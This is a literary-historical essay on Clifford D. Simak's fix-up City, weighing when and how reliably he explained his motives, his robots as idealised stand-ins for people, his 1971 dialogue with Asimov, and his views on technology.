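# What Clifford D. Simak Said About City, Robots and Technology

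## Simak, the book City and the record of his statements

Clifford D. Simak (1904–1988) was an American newspaperman who wrote science fiction in his spare time for most of his working life. His best-known book, *City* (1952), is a set of linked stories in which people leave the Earth to intelligent dogs, who are looked after by robots. Simak explained fairly often why he had written the book, what his robots stood for and whether he distrusted technology. But nearly all of those explanations date from the 1970s and early 1980s, when he was looking back on stories from the 1940s.

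Simak grew up on a farm near Millville, Wisconsin, in a house on a bluff above the Wisconsin River, a few miles from where it meets the Mississippi. Sharp (2023), in *A Pastoral Philosophy of Clifford D. Simak*, describes the place as a world of horses and oil lamps. Simak taught school before going into newspapers, a career that SF Encyclopedia's *Simak, Clifford D* dates from 1929 to 1976. For the first ten years he moved around small Midwestern papers, where the hours left him little time for fiction. In 1939 he settled in Minneapolis, where he worked as an editor and science journalist until he retired at 72.

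Simak's first published story, "The World of the Red Sun", came out in December 1931. He largely stopped writing science fiction after 1933 and returned to it in 1938, when John W. Campbell became editor of the magazine *Astounding*. He went on to write more than 140 stories and, after 1960, about a novel a year. *Way Station* (1963), about a Wisconsin farmer who keeps a stopover for travelling aliens, won a Hugo, the award that science fiction fans vote on.

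### The book

*City* follows one family, the Websters, and their house over thousands of years. In the opening stories, cheap flight and atomic power make cities pointless, and people scatter to country estates with robot servants. After a few generations they can hardly bear to leave home. Only Jerome Webster could save a dying Martian philosopher, but his robot butler, Jenkins, is so sure he will not travel that it never tells him the ship has come. The philosopher dies, and an idea that might have solved many human problems is lost. A later Webster gives dogs the power of speech. Then a man named Fowler and his dog, Towser, take on the bodies of a Jovian animal to explore Jupiter, and find their senses and minds so much improved that neither wants to change back. Fowler eventually returns to tell people, and most of humankind leaves for Jupiter.

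A few thousand people stay behind in Geneva. Jon Webster seals them in so that the dogs can develop without human interference. The dogs build a peaceful society of talking animals, with robots serving as their hands and Jenkins, now about seven thousand years old, watching over them. Long before, a human mutant had helped the ants towards civilization. The ants now put up a building that never stops growing, and the animals move away into other dimensions. In "Epilog", the ninth story, Jenkins is alone with the mice and the ants, and he discovers that the ants are dead. A spaceship lands with robots who left the Earth ages ago, and they invite Jenkins to work on other worlds.

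The book presents the tales as old legends that dogs tell around the fire. A preface and notes, supposedly written by a scholar of the dogs' time, introduce the stories and describe the scholarly disputes about them, chiefly over whether Man ever existed. When pups ask what a city or a war was, nobody can give them a definite answer. In *Stories the Dogs Tell*, a review for Black Gate, Mark R. Kelly points out two of the scholars' mistakes. They assume that dogs invented robots, since robots make such convenient hands for dogs, and they dismiss space travel because they believe the stars are only lights hanging in the sky.

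Simak wrote this frame for the 1952 book, so magazine readers of the 1940s never saw it. Campbell printed seven of the eight stories in *Astounding*: "City" (May 1944), "Huddling Place" (July 1944), "Census" (September 1944), "Desertion" (November 1944), "Paradise" (June 1946), "Hobbies" (November 1946) and "Aesop" (December 1947). The eighth, "The Simple Way", appeared in *Fantastic Adventures* in January 1951 as "The Trouble with Ants". Gnome Press, a small New York firm, published 5,000 copies of the collection in May 1952. Science fiction readers call such a book a fix-up, meaning that the author joined stories first published separately, often with new linking passages. The jacket described it as a novel. According to the entry *City* in an online bibliography of the press, novels sold better. The copyright page omitted "Desertion" by mistake, according to the same entry. The book won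 the International Fantasy Award in 1953, ahead of Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano*.

"Epilog" came two decades later. Campbell died in 1971, and the writer Harry Harrison planned a memorial anthology as a last issue of the old *Astounding* and asked Simak for a final City story. Simak told two fan interviewers, Truesdale and McGuire (1975), in *Classic Clifford D. Simak Interview*, that he was very reluctant because he considered the sequence finished, but agreed partly for Campbell's sake and partly because he was flattered to be asked. He thought the story could have been better. The anthology appeared in 1973, and an Ace Books paperback later added the story to *City*. Coats (2019), in *City by Clifford D. Simak*, dates that edition to 1980, but the catalogue Author Wars' *City* lists it as an October 1981 printing with an author's note on how "Epilog" came about, and SF Encyclopedia also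 gives 1981.

So Simak wrote *City* in stages. He published half of the original stories during the Second World War and the other half between 1946 and 1951. The doubts about whether Man existed date from 1952, and the ending with Jenkins and the spaceship dates from 1973. When Simak gives a reason in an interview for writing *City*, it may apply to only some of these parts.

### What Simak said, and when

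Most of the people who interviewed Simak were fans writing for fanzines, amateur magazines made by and for science fiction readers. The main exceptions are James Gunn, a scholar and novelist who filmed him, Muriel Becker, who compiled his bibliography, and Darrell Schweitzer, whose interview ran in the professional magazine *Amazing Stories*. The blog Science Fiction Ruminations found and summarized nine of the interviews. The subjects listed below for the interviews by Gunn, Walker, Young, Brohaugh, Truesdale (1978), Becker and Laskowski come from those summaries.

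| Held or written | Published | Interviewer or occasion | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| By February 1941 | February 1941 | Article in the fanzine *Fantasite* | Where science fiction was heading |
| 1953 | September 1953 | Talk to Minneapolis branch library staff | What science fiction is; its trends and predictions |
| 1971 | Speech on records, and in print in 2006 | World Science Fiction Convention, Boston: guest-of-honour speech and a dialogue with Isaac Asimov | Old and new styles of science fiction; robots |
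| 1971 | On film | James Gunn, at the same convention | Early career; the origins of *City* |
| January–June 1972 | Spring 1975 | Paul Walker, *Luna Monthly* | Fantasy, religion, technology, the countryside |
| May 1973 | May 1975 | Jim Young, *Rune* | Two possible human futures; favourite authors |
| 19 April 1975 | May 1975 | Dave Truesdale and Paul McGuire, *Tangent* | Writing habits; rereading *City* |
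| 1976 | 1976 | Foreword to the Ace paperback of *City* | Why he wrote the book |
| Not stated | June 1976 | Bill Brohaugh, *Janus* | Fantasy, respect for life, craft |
| Not stated | March 1978 | Dave Truesdale, *The Diversifier* | The "Golden Age" of science fiction; Campbell |
| Autumn 1977 to summer 1978 (inferred) | February 1980 | Darrell Schweitzer, *Amazing Stories* | Ordinary heroes, aliens, disarmament |
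| 1978 | 1980 | Muriel Becker, in her bibliography | Family, publications, Campbell |
| 1980 | July 1981 | George Laskowski, *Lan's Lantern* | Robots, faith, old age, technology |

Simak also wrote a foreword for the 1973 anthology *Future City*, which Author Wars' *Foreword (Future City)* lists, and the author's note of 1981. The *Minneapolis Tribune* interviewed him on 26 August 1976 to mark his retirement, but Science Fiction Ruminations has looked for the interview without finding it.

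Schweitzer's *Interview with Clifford D. Simak*, which a fan put online in 2011, probably took place between the autumn of 1977 and the summer of 1978, roughly two years before *Amazing* printed it. In it, Simak remarks that a helicopter was shot down over North Korea "last summer" and that the President sensibly refused to make a fuss. A telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Pyongyang (1977) dates the American helicopter incident to 14 July of that year, which gives the range above if "last summer" meant the summer of 1977. No later incident fits, because Deseret News' *Last Straying into N. Korea Airspace Was in '77* (1994) gives 1977 as the last time an American helicopter had crossed the border (its date of 4 July looks like a misprint). The magazine's introductory note gives Simak's job as special features editor of the *Minneapolis Star*, from which he retired in 1976, but the note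 was probably out of date, since he also complains about *Star Wars*, a film of 1977.

### How far the statements can be trusted

The biggest weakness of the record is the gap in the middle. Apart from the occasional newspaper piece, nobody seems to have interviewed Simak before 1971, a quarter of a century after most of the City stories. Science Fiction Ruminations, which has looked for earlier interviews, attributes their absence to his newspaper job, which left him little time for fan activity.

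Little survives from nearer the time. The 1941 article, which Science Fiction Ruminations transcribed from a poor scan with a few words guessed, predates the first City story by three years and does not mention robots. A newspaper article of 27 June 1952, which the Gnome Press bibliography quotes, reports Simak's comment on the automatic lawnmower that a man watches cut his grass at the start of *City*. A real one had made the front page the week before, and Simak was "somewhat chagrined" to have been only eight years ahead.

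The 1953 library talk is far more substantial. Science Fiction Ruminations' *Exploration Log 16* (2026) reproduces its text. Simak told the librarians that in the early 1940s writers had tended to picture societies that had made war impossible, or worlds that war had destroyed, because the real war hung over everyone. This is the closest thing to a contemporary account of the mood in which he began *City*, but he was describing writers in general. He also said that most science fiction writers might scoff at the idea that world conditions preoccupied them. He never mentioned *City*, which had come out the year before, even when he said that about ninety per cent of current science fiction books came from old magazines, as *City* had, and that some were "pretty awful". He mentioned robots once, in a list of popular themes.

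We have to rely mostly on the late interviews for Simak's own motives, and he himself gave a reason to be careful with them. When Harrison asked for "Epilog", Simak had not read *City* for fifteen years or more. He reread it to recover the spirit, found the writing crude and juvenile, and badly wanted to rewrite it. He told Truesdale and McGuire that he could now make a better-crafted book but would lose its spirit, since he no longer thought as he had when he wrote it. Gunn filmed him in 1971, probably before this rereading, so when Simak talked on film about the origins of *City*, he had likely not opened the book since the 1950s. He had reread it by the time of the 1976 foreword, but that would not have restored his memory of why he wrote it.

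A couple of Simak's recollections can be checked, with mixed results. His account of the kind of hero he wanted in his early stories holds up well. He told Becker in 1978 that he had wanted real people, such as football players, farmers and old soldiers, and the 1941 article names the same three among the heroes that science fiction could now use.

The accounts of how Simak discovered science fiction magazines don't agree. In 1953 he said that he had been reading them since they first appeared, in about 1926. In the Gunn interview, as Science Fiction Ruminations summarizes it, he picked up an early issue of *Amazing* in high school, but he turned 22 in 1926. He told Schweitzer that he had already spent a few years on newspapers and grown restless before he saw his first copy, which would have been in about 1930. People tidy up their own stories, and he may have been teaching in a high school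 at the time, which a summary could easily have garbled. But if he was this imprecise about an event he clearly treasured, his later accounts of what he felt while writing a particular story in 1944 also deserve some caution.

The interviewers also shaped the record. In the early 1970s Simak was publishing odd mixtures of fantasy and science fiction, with goblins and ghosts, and fans asked about those. He often said only a few sentences about *City* in a conversation about something else. Truesdale and McGuire interviewed him as he left a panel, for about half an hour and without prepared questions. Their printed version accidentally left out some of his remarks, which were unavailable until Truesdale released the restored tape in 2014.

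Copying also introduces errors. One of the summaries on Science Fiction Ruminations twice dates *City* to 1959. Even direct quotations differ. In the fan transcription of Schweitzer's interview, Simak says that humanity is "too entranced" with its toys of destruction, while the blog, quoting the same page of *Amazing*, has "tremendously entranced". The gist is the same, but an argument that depends on a single word of Simak's needs to be checked against the original printing or the tape.

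## Why he said he wrote City

Simak said that the Second World War had disillusioned him with people, and that he wrote *City* both to protest against war and to imagine a kinder world. He told James Gunn this on film in 1971. In 1976 he discussed it again in a new foreword for the Ace paperback, which the catalogue Author Wars dates to September of that year. The novelist Robert Silverberg quotes another statement by Simak at some length in *Introduction to Clifford Simak's City*, an essay for a 1995 edition.

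### The account he gave

Simak told Gunn that he had been "terribly disillusioned" by what the human race "was doing to itself" and upset that countries could go on using war as national policy. News of Dachau and other concentration camps made him think about a world he would want to live in. According to the summary on Science Fiction Ruminations, he called the book a "plea" for intellectual honesty, kindness and brotherhood.

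In the statement Silverberg quotes, Simak says he wrote the series "in a revulsion against mass killing and as a protest against war". He also calls it "a sort of wish fulfillment", a world with the gentleness and courage he thought the real one needed. It was nostalgic too, because he missed an older world that would never come back. He says he made the dogs and robots the kind of people he would like to live with, and that they had to be dogs or robots "because people were not that kind of folks".

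Silverberg dates this only to "many years afterward" and gives no source. It may come from Sam Moskowitz's *Seekers of Tomorrow*, a 1966 book of profiles of science fiction writers. If so, it predates the Gunn film, but Simak would still have been looking back fifteen years to the last of the original stories and more than twenty to the first.

Simak's account is less consistent than he makes it sound, because someone who protests or pleads usually hopes that people will listen, but he made his better world by leaving people out of it. Silverberg concludes that the book is "basically an excursion into misanthropy" by a kind man who had lost patience with his own species. Sharp also reports Simak saying that he couldn't bear a future dominated by humans, but doesn't identify the interview. The plot mostly supports Silverberg. Most people in *City* leave by choice rather than being wiped out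 by war or plague, and then Jon Webster and later Jenkins decide that the animals will be safer without the rest.

Simak sounded gentler when he talked to Gunn. He told him that *Time and Again* (1950), a novel about the brotherhood of all living creatures, was one of his earliest attempts to say something substantial. That is a slightly odd choice if he had begun *City* as a deliberate protest against war six or seven years earlier. Perhaps he came to see *City* as a protest only afterwards, or was just naming books as they occurred to him.

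The nostalgia is easier to believe, because he also described it elsewhere. He told Paul Walker in 1972 that he had found a peace in the countryside of his childhood that he found nowhere else, and that he could not abide a city. But he also admitted that he felt "faintly disappointed and slightly alien" when he went back, because the place no longer matched the picture in his mind. In another passage that Silverberg quotes, he remembers hunting with "a long string of noble squirrel and coon dogs", which probably helps explain why dogs inherit the Earth in City.

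Still, Simak was critical of his own dream. In the first City story, people get what he longed for, a house in the country with a trout stream, but by the second story they are too frightened to leave it. "Wish fulfillment" describes the dogs' society much better than it describes the Websters' estate.

### Which news could have shaped which stories

The earliest date for any of the stories is July 1943, when Simak sent the fourth, "Desertion", to Campbell, according to Sýkora (2021). *Post-dog tales about human extinction* relies on David Wixon, Simak's literary executor, for the contents of Simak's journals. Simak sent the story ten months before *Astounding* printed "City" and 21 months before American troops reached Dachau on 29 April 1945. All four stories published in 1944 appeared before the troops reached Dachau, and so before Hiroshima (6 August 1945) and the Japanese surrender.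 If Simak meant the newsreels and photographs of the liberated camps, they cannot have inspired the first half of the series.

But Simak could have heard about the camps before they were liberated. Dachau opened in March 1933, and American newspapers wrote about it during the 1930s. In December 1942 the Allied governments publicly condemned Germany's extermination of the Jews, and American papers carried the declaration. Sharp says (again without a source) that Simak was his newspaper's wire editor and spent his working days on war news. So he could well have had the camps in mind in 1943. However, Dachau became widely known in America only in 1945, and he may have later connected it with a dread that was vaguer when he first felt it.

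The table sets the magazine dates beside the part that killing plays in each plot.

| Story | Issue | Killing in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| "City" | May 1944 | Police and armed squatters nearly fight over abandoned houses |
| "Huddling Place" | July 1944 | None; a surgeon fails to reach a dying friend |
| "Census" | September 1944 | None among people; the mutant Joe kicks a furrow through the anthill he has improved |
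| "Desertion" | November 1944 | None; Fowler has sent men out, apparently to their deaths, and goes himself rather than send another |
| "Paradise" | June 1946 | Tyler Webster could stop the exodus to Jupiter by killing one man, and doesn't |
| "Hobbies" | November 1946 | None; Jon Webster shuts the last humans away from the peaceful dogs |
| "Aesop" | December 1947 | A human reinvents the bow and kills a robin, and Jenkins takes the remaining humans to another world |
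| "The Simple Way" | January 1951 | Poison would stop the ants, but Jenkins will not use it |

Killing is the central problem in three of the four later stories and hardly matters in the first four. In "Paradise" nobody has murdered anyone for 125 years, and Webster lets humankind go sooner than break that record. By "The Simple Way" the animals have kept the same rule for thousands of years, and it costs them the Earth. Simak's phrase about a revulsion against mass killing fits these stories very well, and he could have written all of them after the news of 1945. (He need not have. "Desertion" waited sixteen months for publication, and if "Paradise" waited as long, he wrote it before the liberation of Dachau.)

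The 1944 stories fit his other word, "disillusioned", better. They are about people who have everything they need and still fail one another. "Desertion" probably has the closest connection to the war, since Fowler is a commander who can no longer bear to order young men out of the door. *A World Gone to the Dogs*, Fletcher Vredenburgh's article in Black Gate, calls the story a direct response, in 1943, to reports of the Holocaust, and credits the point to an essay by Silverberg. Sýkora also gives 1943, but Silverberg makes no such claim in the 1995 introduction. The story also ends with a man and his dog delighted by their new bodies. Simak may have wanted to escape from the news when he wrote it, but "direct response" seems too strong.

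Sharp notices that the book version of "City" mentions atomic bombs, though the story first appeared in May 1944, before Hiroshima, and suspects a later change to the text. That is possible, but Simak could have thought of the bomb by then. *Astounding* had printed Cleve Cartmill's "Deadline", a story about an atomic bomb, two issues earlier, in March 1944. Simak told the Minneapolis librarians in 1953 that federal agents had then gone to Campbell to find out who had been talking. Comparing the book with the May 1944 issue would settle the matter.

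It is also unclear whether Simak had a series in mind when he began. Wixon, whom Sýkora quotes, says that nothing in "Desertion" hints at a place in any series. Sýkora argues that Campbell at first refused the story because he disliked the idea of people giving up their humanity, and that Simak then had to write three others to lead up to it. Wixon is more cautious. He calls Campbell's reason a mystery and wonders whether Simak or Campbell already had a longer sequence in view and kept "Desertion" back for it. On either account, a purpose that Simak later gave for the whole series may have come to him partway through.

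Ordinary magazine business also played a part. Readers of *Astounding* voted on each issue's stories, and Silverberg reports that "City" came fourth, "Huddling Place" and "Census" each came second, and "Aesop" came first. Such results give an editor good reason to buy more, but Campbell turned down "The Simple Way". Simak remembered him writing that they had had enough of the series, though other writers suspected that Campbell found the ending too hopeless for humankind. Simak sold the story to a weaker magazine. He may simply have wanted to sell something he had already written, but the fact that he took the series to its bleak conclusion after its editor had lost interest slightly supports his own account.

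### What he said in the 1950s

Simak's only recorded comment on *City* from the year it came out is a joke about the automatic lawnmower. It appeared in a light local item, where nobody would expect him to mention concentration camps. Still, he was treating the book as a forecast, and a year later he told the librarians that science fiction was, loosely speaking, "the business of prediction". Silverberg doubts that Simak ever seriously expected the future in *City* to happen.

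The 1953 talk is more useful for Simak's account of fashions in science fiction. He said writers moved from wartime stories about societies without war, or worlds ruined by it, to galactic empires, and then to atomic bomb stories at the end of the war, until they had exhausted that subject. By 1953 he saw a "rather wistful groping toward shadowy utopias", with many writers concerned about peace, brotherhood and true understanding among men.

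The dogs' world in *City*, a civilization that has made war impossible, belongs to the first of these fashions, although Simak wrote most of it after the fashion had passed. The last one sounds even more like *City*. "Brotherhood" is the word he used to Gunn about the book in 1971, and "true understanding" is what the Martian's philosophy gives people in "Paradise", where everyone can suddenly grasp another person's point of view. Simak may have been several years ahead of the fashion, or he may have later described his wartime motives partly in the language of the early 1950s, or both.

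In the transcript on Science Fiction Ruminations, Simak's remark that such writers might scoff at being called preoccupied with world conditions reads more like professional modesty than a claim that the war had not affected the stories. On its own it sounds like a denial, but he was assuring his audience that the writers were substantial citizens rather than "glamor boys", and he immediately added that a surprising number of them, including newspapermen, had jobs close to the problems of the day.

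The best evidence from the period is probably in the book itself. On the first page of the 1952 edition, published nineteen years before Simak spoke with Gunn, the pups ask what a war is. So the case for *City* as a book against war doesn't rest only on what he remembered in old age.

### Rereading the book

Simak told Truesdale and McGuire in 1975 that rewriting *City* would take away its spirit. A writer's values change, he said, and what was important twenty years ago is not so important today. He also thought it dangerous for writers to analyze themselves and their own work, a caution that applies to his explanations of *City*.

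In the same interview he was unenthusiastic about stories that project the urgent issues of the day into the future. He thought they lacked lasting quality, and he preferred to write about "the human heart". Although he had traced *City* to Dachau four years earlier, the book has no Nazis or battles, and the war appears only as a general fear of what people do to each other. Simak may well have felt that *City* had lasted for that reason.

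Simak didn't define the spirit he was afraid of losing, but "Epilog" gives some idea of it, because he said that story at least kept to the spirit of the older ones. Sýkora explains that Simak wrote it as the story of Jenkins rather than of the Websters and the dogs. Jenkins is an old robot who has outlived everyone he looked after and has to decide whether to leave home. The plot contains no protest against war. If "Epilog" does capture the spirit of *City*, then loss and loyalty were at least as much a part of that spirit as anger.

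### Organized labor

In September 2024, the fanzine *Journey Planet* published an article by the blogger behind Science Fiction Ruminations on the role of organized labor in Simak's science fiction of the 1940s and 1950s. Science Fiction Ruminations' *Exploration Log 9* (2025) gives the article's title as "We Must Start Over Again and Find Some Other Way of Life". In his reported explanations of *City*, Simak talks about war, kindness and nostalgia, but not unions.

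The opening stories offer plenty of material for such a reading, at least if it covers work and unemployment as well as unions. In "City", hydroponics has closed the farms. John Webster loses his job with the Chamber of Commerce after telling the council that the city is dead, and a Bureau of Human Adjustment hires him to help people whom progress has left behind. By "Census", robots do the work that the squatters' families used to do. Simak told the librarians that about half of current science fiction dealt with the structure of society and its weak spots, so he probably would not have objected to a critic looking for social questions in his stories.

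The labor reading would conflict with Simak's account only if it were offered as his motive for writing *City*, and nothing he is known to have said supports that. As a reading of the stories, it adds something he left out, and the two subjects can appear in the same plot. In Simak's 1955 story "Full Cycle", the cities have emptied and Americans roam the country in trailers with a new culture of their own. Science Fiction Ruminations' *Clifford D. Simak's Worlds Without End* (2024) recounts that the main character, an ageing scholar, attributes the change to fear of nuclear war, saying people had lain awake too many nights listening for the bomb.

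## Robots as stand-ins for people

Simak explained his robots most fully in 1971, in a dialogue with Isaac Asimov at the World Science Fiction Convention in Boston. The convention's proceedings print it as "The Robot's Place in Society". Asimov was by then the best-known writer of robot stories, and the two men had become friends by letter before they met, according to Science Fiction Ruminations' *Exploration Log 4* (2024). Both had written about robots for Campbell in the 1940s. But in Boston, Asimov was often talking about machines that people might really build, while Simak was mostly thinking of characters in stories.

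### Three kinds of robot

Simak said a writer could use a robot as just a machine, as a surrogate for a person, or as "the kind of people that people should be".

All three appear in *City*. The robots that replace the squatters in "Census" are just machines, and any efficient equipment would serve the plot as well. Jenkins in "Huddling Place" is a surrogate for a person. An elderly human butler could have sent Jerome Webster's ship away for the same reason, and the story would hardly change. Jenkins has become the better kind of person by "The Simple Way", when he refuses to poison the ants.

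Simak credited Jenkins with getting him "hooked on robots", so he probably got the idea of a robot as a better person from the character, rather than creating Jenkins to express it. In 1971 he was describing what Jenkins had become. When Jenkins first appeared, in July 1944, he was a stock figure, the servant who knows his master's mind, and his first important decision led to a great philosopher's death, which made him a poor example of how people should behave.

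The phrase also goes further than the older statement that Silverberg quotes, in which Simak calls the dogs and robots the kind of people he would like to live with, because a person can be pleasant to live with without being a model for everyone else.

### Why the ideals went to robots

Simak used robots as stand-ins for people because a robot can hold ideals that would look wrong in a human and would not occur to an alien. It can also preserve those ideals after humans are gone.

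Later in the decade, in *Interview with Clifford D. Simak*, he said that he was against heroes because "They make the rest of us look so damn bad." He was talking about men who always succeed, but the same surely applies to men who are always good. Readers would find a human who stayed patient and kind through every disappointment priggish, or suspect the author of preaching, but they more readily accept such behavior from a robot butler.

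The part about aliens is harder to reconcile with his other statements. In 1953 he told the Minneapolis librarians that a writer must make aliens non-human enough for readers to accept them as aliens, according to the transcript on Science Fiction Ruminations. An alien with human ideals would fail that test, whereas a robot could have learned them from the people who built it. But Simak also told Schweitzer that he had tried for years without success to create a true alien, and that writers can only twist human concepts into strange shapes. If so, a writer can give human ideals to an alien about as easily as to a robot, and Simak often did in his own fiction. The aliens of *Way Station*, for example, belong to a galactic community that is trying to keep the peace. In 1976 he said that he based his aliens on "a very deep respect for all kinds of life", a remark that Science Fiction Ruminations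 quotes from the fanzine *Janus*.

What a robot has over an alien, I would guess most readers feel, is that it was there.

Jenkins knew the Websters, and he can pass on the best of them to dogs who have never met a human being. This works with the dogs for thousands of years, but less well with people, one of whom reinvents the bow in "Aesop". Simak may have thought people should be like Jenkins, but in that story he seems to doubt that they can be.

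*A Choice of Gods* was new at the time of the convention, where Simak told Gunn that he hoped people would like it. In the novel, nearly all humans have vanished from the Earth. The few who remain live for thousands of years, and many of them learn to travel to the stars with their minds. They give up technology and religion, but a group of robots moves into a monastery and continues to study Christianity.

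The robots in *A Choice of Gods* carry an ideal that would look normal in a human, since human monks have done the same for centuries. Simak told Jim Young in 1973 that Walter M. Miller's *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, in which monks preserve scraps of science after a nuclear war, was one of the finest books in science fiction, according to Science Fiction Ruminations. So the fear that an ideal would look wrong in a human doesn't explain the use of robots in *A Choice of Gods*. The robots carry the ideal because the people have lost interest in it.

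Simak was proud of the book. He told Becker in 1978 that it "did have something to say", although it had no hero, no villain and no action. His agent was appalled, but the publisher paid him his biggest advance, as Science Fiction Ruminations reports.

It is less clear whether he thought the religion itself was worth preserving. In 1972 he told Walker that he was religious and could not believe that the universe had come about by pure chance. But in 1980 he told the fanzine *Lan's Lantern* that people might become a better race if they didn't cling so closely to faith. Science Fiction Ruminations relates that he knew of towns where people would not shop at a store run by a member of another congregation. Perhaps robots appealed to him as keepers of a religion because they did not live among rival congregations.

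### The Three Laws

Asimov's robots follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in full in "Runaround", a story in the March 1942 *Astounding*. A robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

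Simak told the Laws' inventor in their dialogue that the Laws may have restricted other writers. The remark was in keeping with his dislike of rules. When Schweitzer brought up the convention that science fiction should not contain dragons, Simak asked, "Who in the hell makes these rules?" In the 1953 talk on Science Fiction Ruminations, he had described robot stories as a field that one writer opened and others developed, and said that no group of stories could use it up. But if every writer adopts the first writer's laws, they may leave most of the field unexplored.

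Not every writer adopted them. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", which *Astounding* published in 1947, robots protect people by forbidding them to do almost anything. Simak had also taken a different approach while writing for the same editor. Black Gate's reviewer finds no noticeable influence of Asimov on the robots in *City*, and describes them as elegant, serene servants like those in *A Choice of Gods*.

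Jenkins would fit Asimov's Laws poorly, because they put human beings first and he does so less and less as the series goes on. The First Law protects only humans, so it would not have covered the dying Martian philosopher or the ants. Yet Jenkins spares the ants, and in "Aesop" he sends the humans away.

Asimov also argued in the dialogue that robots could design better robots, which could then design still better ones. He thought robots that became better than human beings would rightly replace them. He had explored this idea on a small scale in "Evidence" (1946), in which a robot politician must convince voters that he is human to win election. SF Encyclopedia notes that the robot does the job far better than the man he replaces.

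Simak neither endorsed nor disputed Asimov's argument, although he had already given the Earth to others in *City*. The argument depends largely on what "better" means. Robots that design other robots will improve them at whatever the designers are aiming for, such as speed or reasoning, and nothing in the argument makes kindness one of the aims. Simak's best robots are better in how they behave, and they don't replace anyone, since most of the humans leave by choice.

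### Whether a robot needs emotions

Simak was more definite about emotions, arguing that robots would need them to work with people. He thought that such robots would have to use judgement, which required some emotion, and that people deal badly with things that have none. People get along with dogs, he said, because dogs have feelings. Asimov replied that designers could build emotions into a robot and keep them rational.

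The dogs are a good example of what people like in a companion, but they don't show that a robot has to feel anything. A robot that only acted fond of its owner might do just as well, as long as the owner didn't know. The claim about judgement is more important because, if it is true, a robot without emotion would make poor decisions even when nobody minded its manner.

Simak's own stories give mixed support to this. In "Huddling Place", Jenkins has plenty of feeling and uses his judgement, and the result is a catastrophe. He doesn't think to ask his master because he is devoted to him and knows his habits so well. An unfeeling machine that passed on every message would have given the philosopher a chance. But Jenkins also refuses to poison the ants, and it is much harder to imagine such a machine refusing.

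Asimov's rational emotions might not have helped either. Asimov presumably wanted to keep something like loyalty and leave out panic and spite, but Jenkins isn't panicking or spiteful when he sends the ship away. His conclusion is reasonable given what he knows of Webster.

Simak added that he was not telling anyone how to build a robot. This seems to have been more than politeness towards Asimov. According to Science Fiction Ruminations' summary of the Walker interview the following year, he regarded robots and aliens as a new mythology, little different from the old one of goblins and ghosts. He had already told the librarians in 1953, with some satisfaction, that few writers still used strange and tricky machines. His argument about emotions makes most sense as an account of what his characters needed, since a robot with no feelings would have been of little use to him as a surrogate for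 a person.

### Tool or person

In a 1980 interview with George Laskowski and Maia for *Lan's Lantern*, Simak said that he treated his robots as "surrogate humans". According to the summary on Science Fiction Ruminations, he expected that man would make robots "so much like himself", though possibly with "no soul". But he also said that people would make them as "tools", even if the robots had names.

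People don't usually make tools in their own image. Anthony Boucher objected to humanlike robots on these grounds in two 1943 *Astounding* stories, which, according to SF Encyclopedia, champion "usuform" robots, built in whatever shape suits the work. If people insist on robots that look and act like themselves, they probably want company as well as work.

According to the blog, Simak and his interviewers were probably discussing "All the Traps of Earth", although they didn't name it. Simak (1960) opens that story with a robot writing an inventory of a family's possessions. After the furniture, paintings, china and silverware, he lists himself last: "One domestic robot, Richard Daniel, antiquated but in good repair." Apart from his name, the entry could describe one of the household objects, even though he wrote it himself. The law requires the authorities to wipe his memory, and he escapes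 into space to keep it.

A name is weak evidence that Simak saw a robot as a person. He habitually named his cars, and he surely didn't think they were people. Owners trade in even cars they are fond of. Richard Daniel would object to being traded in, and his objection is much stronger evidence than his name.

In an essay on his blog, SciFiWright, the novelist John C. Wright argues that a self-aware robot would be a creature and not a tool, because it would have to make a moral judgement when it ranked human safety above obedience and its own survival. He concludes that nobody could build a robot that was both manlike and harmless. The ranking alone doesn't establish this, since a lift door that reopens when it touches someone's arm also puts safety first without making a moral judgement. The argument must therefore depend mainly on self-awareness. Jenkins is clearly self-aware and agonizes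 over his choices, so he would qualify as a creature on Wright's account.

A robot can be both a tool and a person, since people may set out to make a tool and then find that they have made a person. Something similar happened with dogs, which farmers kept for hunting and herding and often came to love. But loving a dog or a robot doesn't settle what its owner owes it, and Simak's metal robots rarely raise the matter because most of them like their work. SF Encyclopedia calls the robots of *City* "the perfect gentlemen's gentlemen rather than mere slaves". That is a fair description of their manners, but nobody offers Jenkins another job until "Epilog".

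Simak's androids are much less content. In *Time and Again*, they are second-class citizens, artificial people of flesh and blood so like humans that they carry an identifying mark on the forehead. The hero, Asher Sutton, returns from a distant star with the message that a kind of destiny accompanies every living thing. Factions then fight a war through time over whether the message applies to androids or only to humans. The androids are the hardest test of the novel's theme of brotherhood, because people made them and want to keep owning them.

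*Galaxy* serialized the novel from October to December 1950, and "The Simple Way" came out the next month. Within a few weeks, readers could have met both androids who demanded equality and a robot who was still serving the family's dogs after thousands of years. Simak apparently saw no need to choose between the two portrayals. According to SF Encyclopedia, the 1951 book has a different ending from the serial, though the change may not have been Simak's. A reader who wants to know how the androids' story ends has to check both versions.

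## Technology and the people who use it

Simak's robots are among the kindest characters he wrote, but Paul Walker, who interviewed him for the fanzine *Luna Monthly* in 1972, thought his fiction mostly treated technology as a menace. Walker took the stories to mean that technology was "not worth the price of anxiety, greed, and nuclear terror" and stood in the way of simple peace of mind. Science Fiction Ruminations quotes Simak's reply: "There is nothing wrong with technology." He placed the blame "in us, not in our machines". He thought people should use technology to better mankind and make life more meaningful, but had instead used it to serve "our commercial-industrial society, which is not the same thing".

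Walker thought that Simak saw machines as harmful in themselves, while Simak said that people used them badly. Later in the decade, Darrell Schweitzer asked him whether people become morally better as their technology improves, and Simak said that they don't. These answers don't necessarily mean that Simak was suspicious of technology in general, since someone who blames people for misusing machines can still be very fond of machines.

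### Harm and misuse

Simak seemed to like technology. He wrote a lot of popular science for his newspaper, and the Minnesota Academy of Science gave him an award for it in 1967. In his 1953 talk to the Minneapolis librarians, he was proud that science fiction had predicted television, the submarine and the bazooka. His pride in the weapons is odd, given how much mass killing revolted him. He told the librarians that a two-stage rocket had already climbed 250 miles and that a three-stage rocket would hit the Moon, which a Soviet rocket did six years later.

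Simak missed country life, but the form of it he imagined for the future depended on machines. The historian Carl Abbott, quoted in Science Fiction Ruminations' *Book Review* (2024) of *Worlds Without End*, argues that Simak saw cities and suburbs as "an unfortunate transition" between the rural nineteenth century and a "broad-acre society" of the twenty-first. In *City*, people can live on such country estates only because they have cheap aircraft, atomic power and food from hydroponic tanks. This suggests that Simak did not think technology was harmful in itself.

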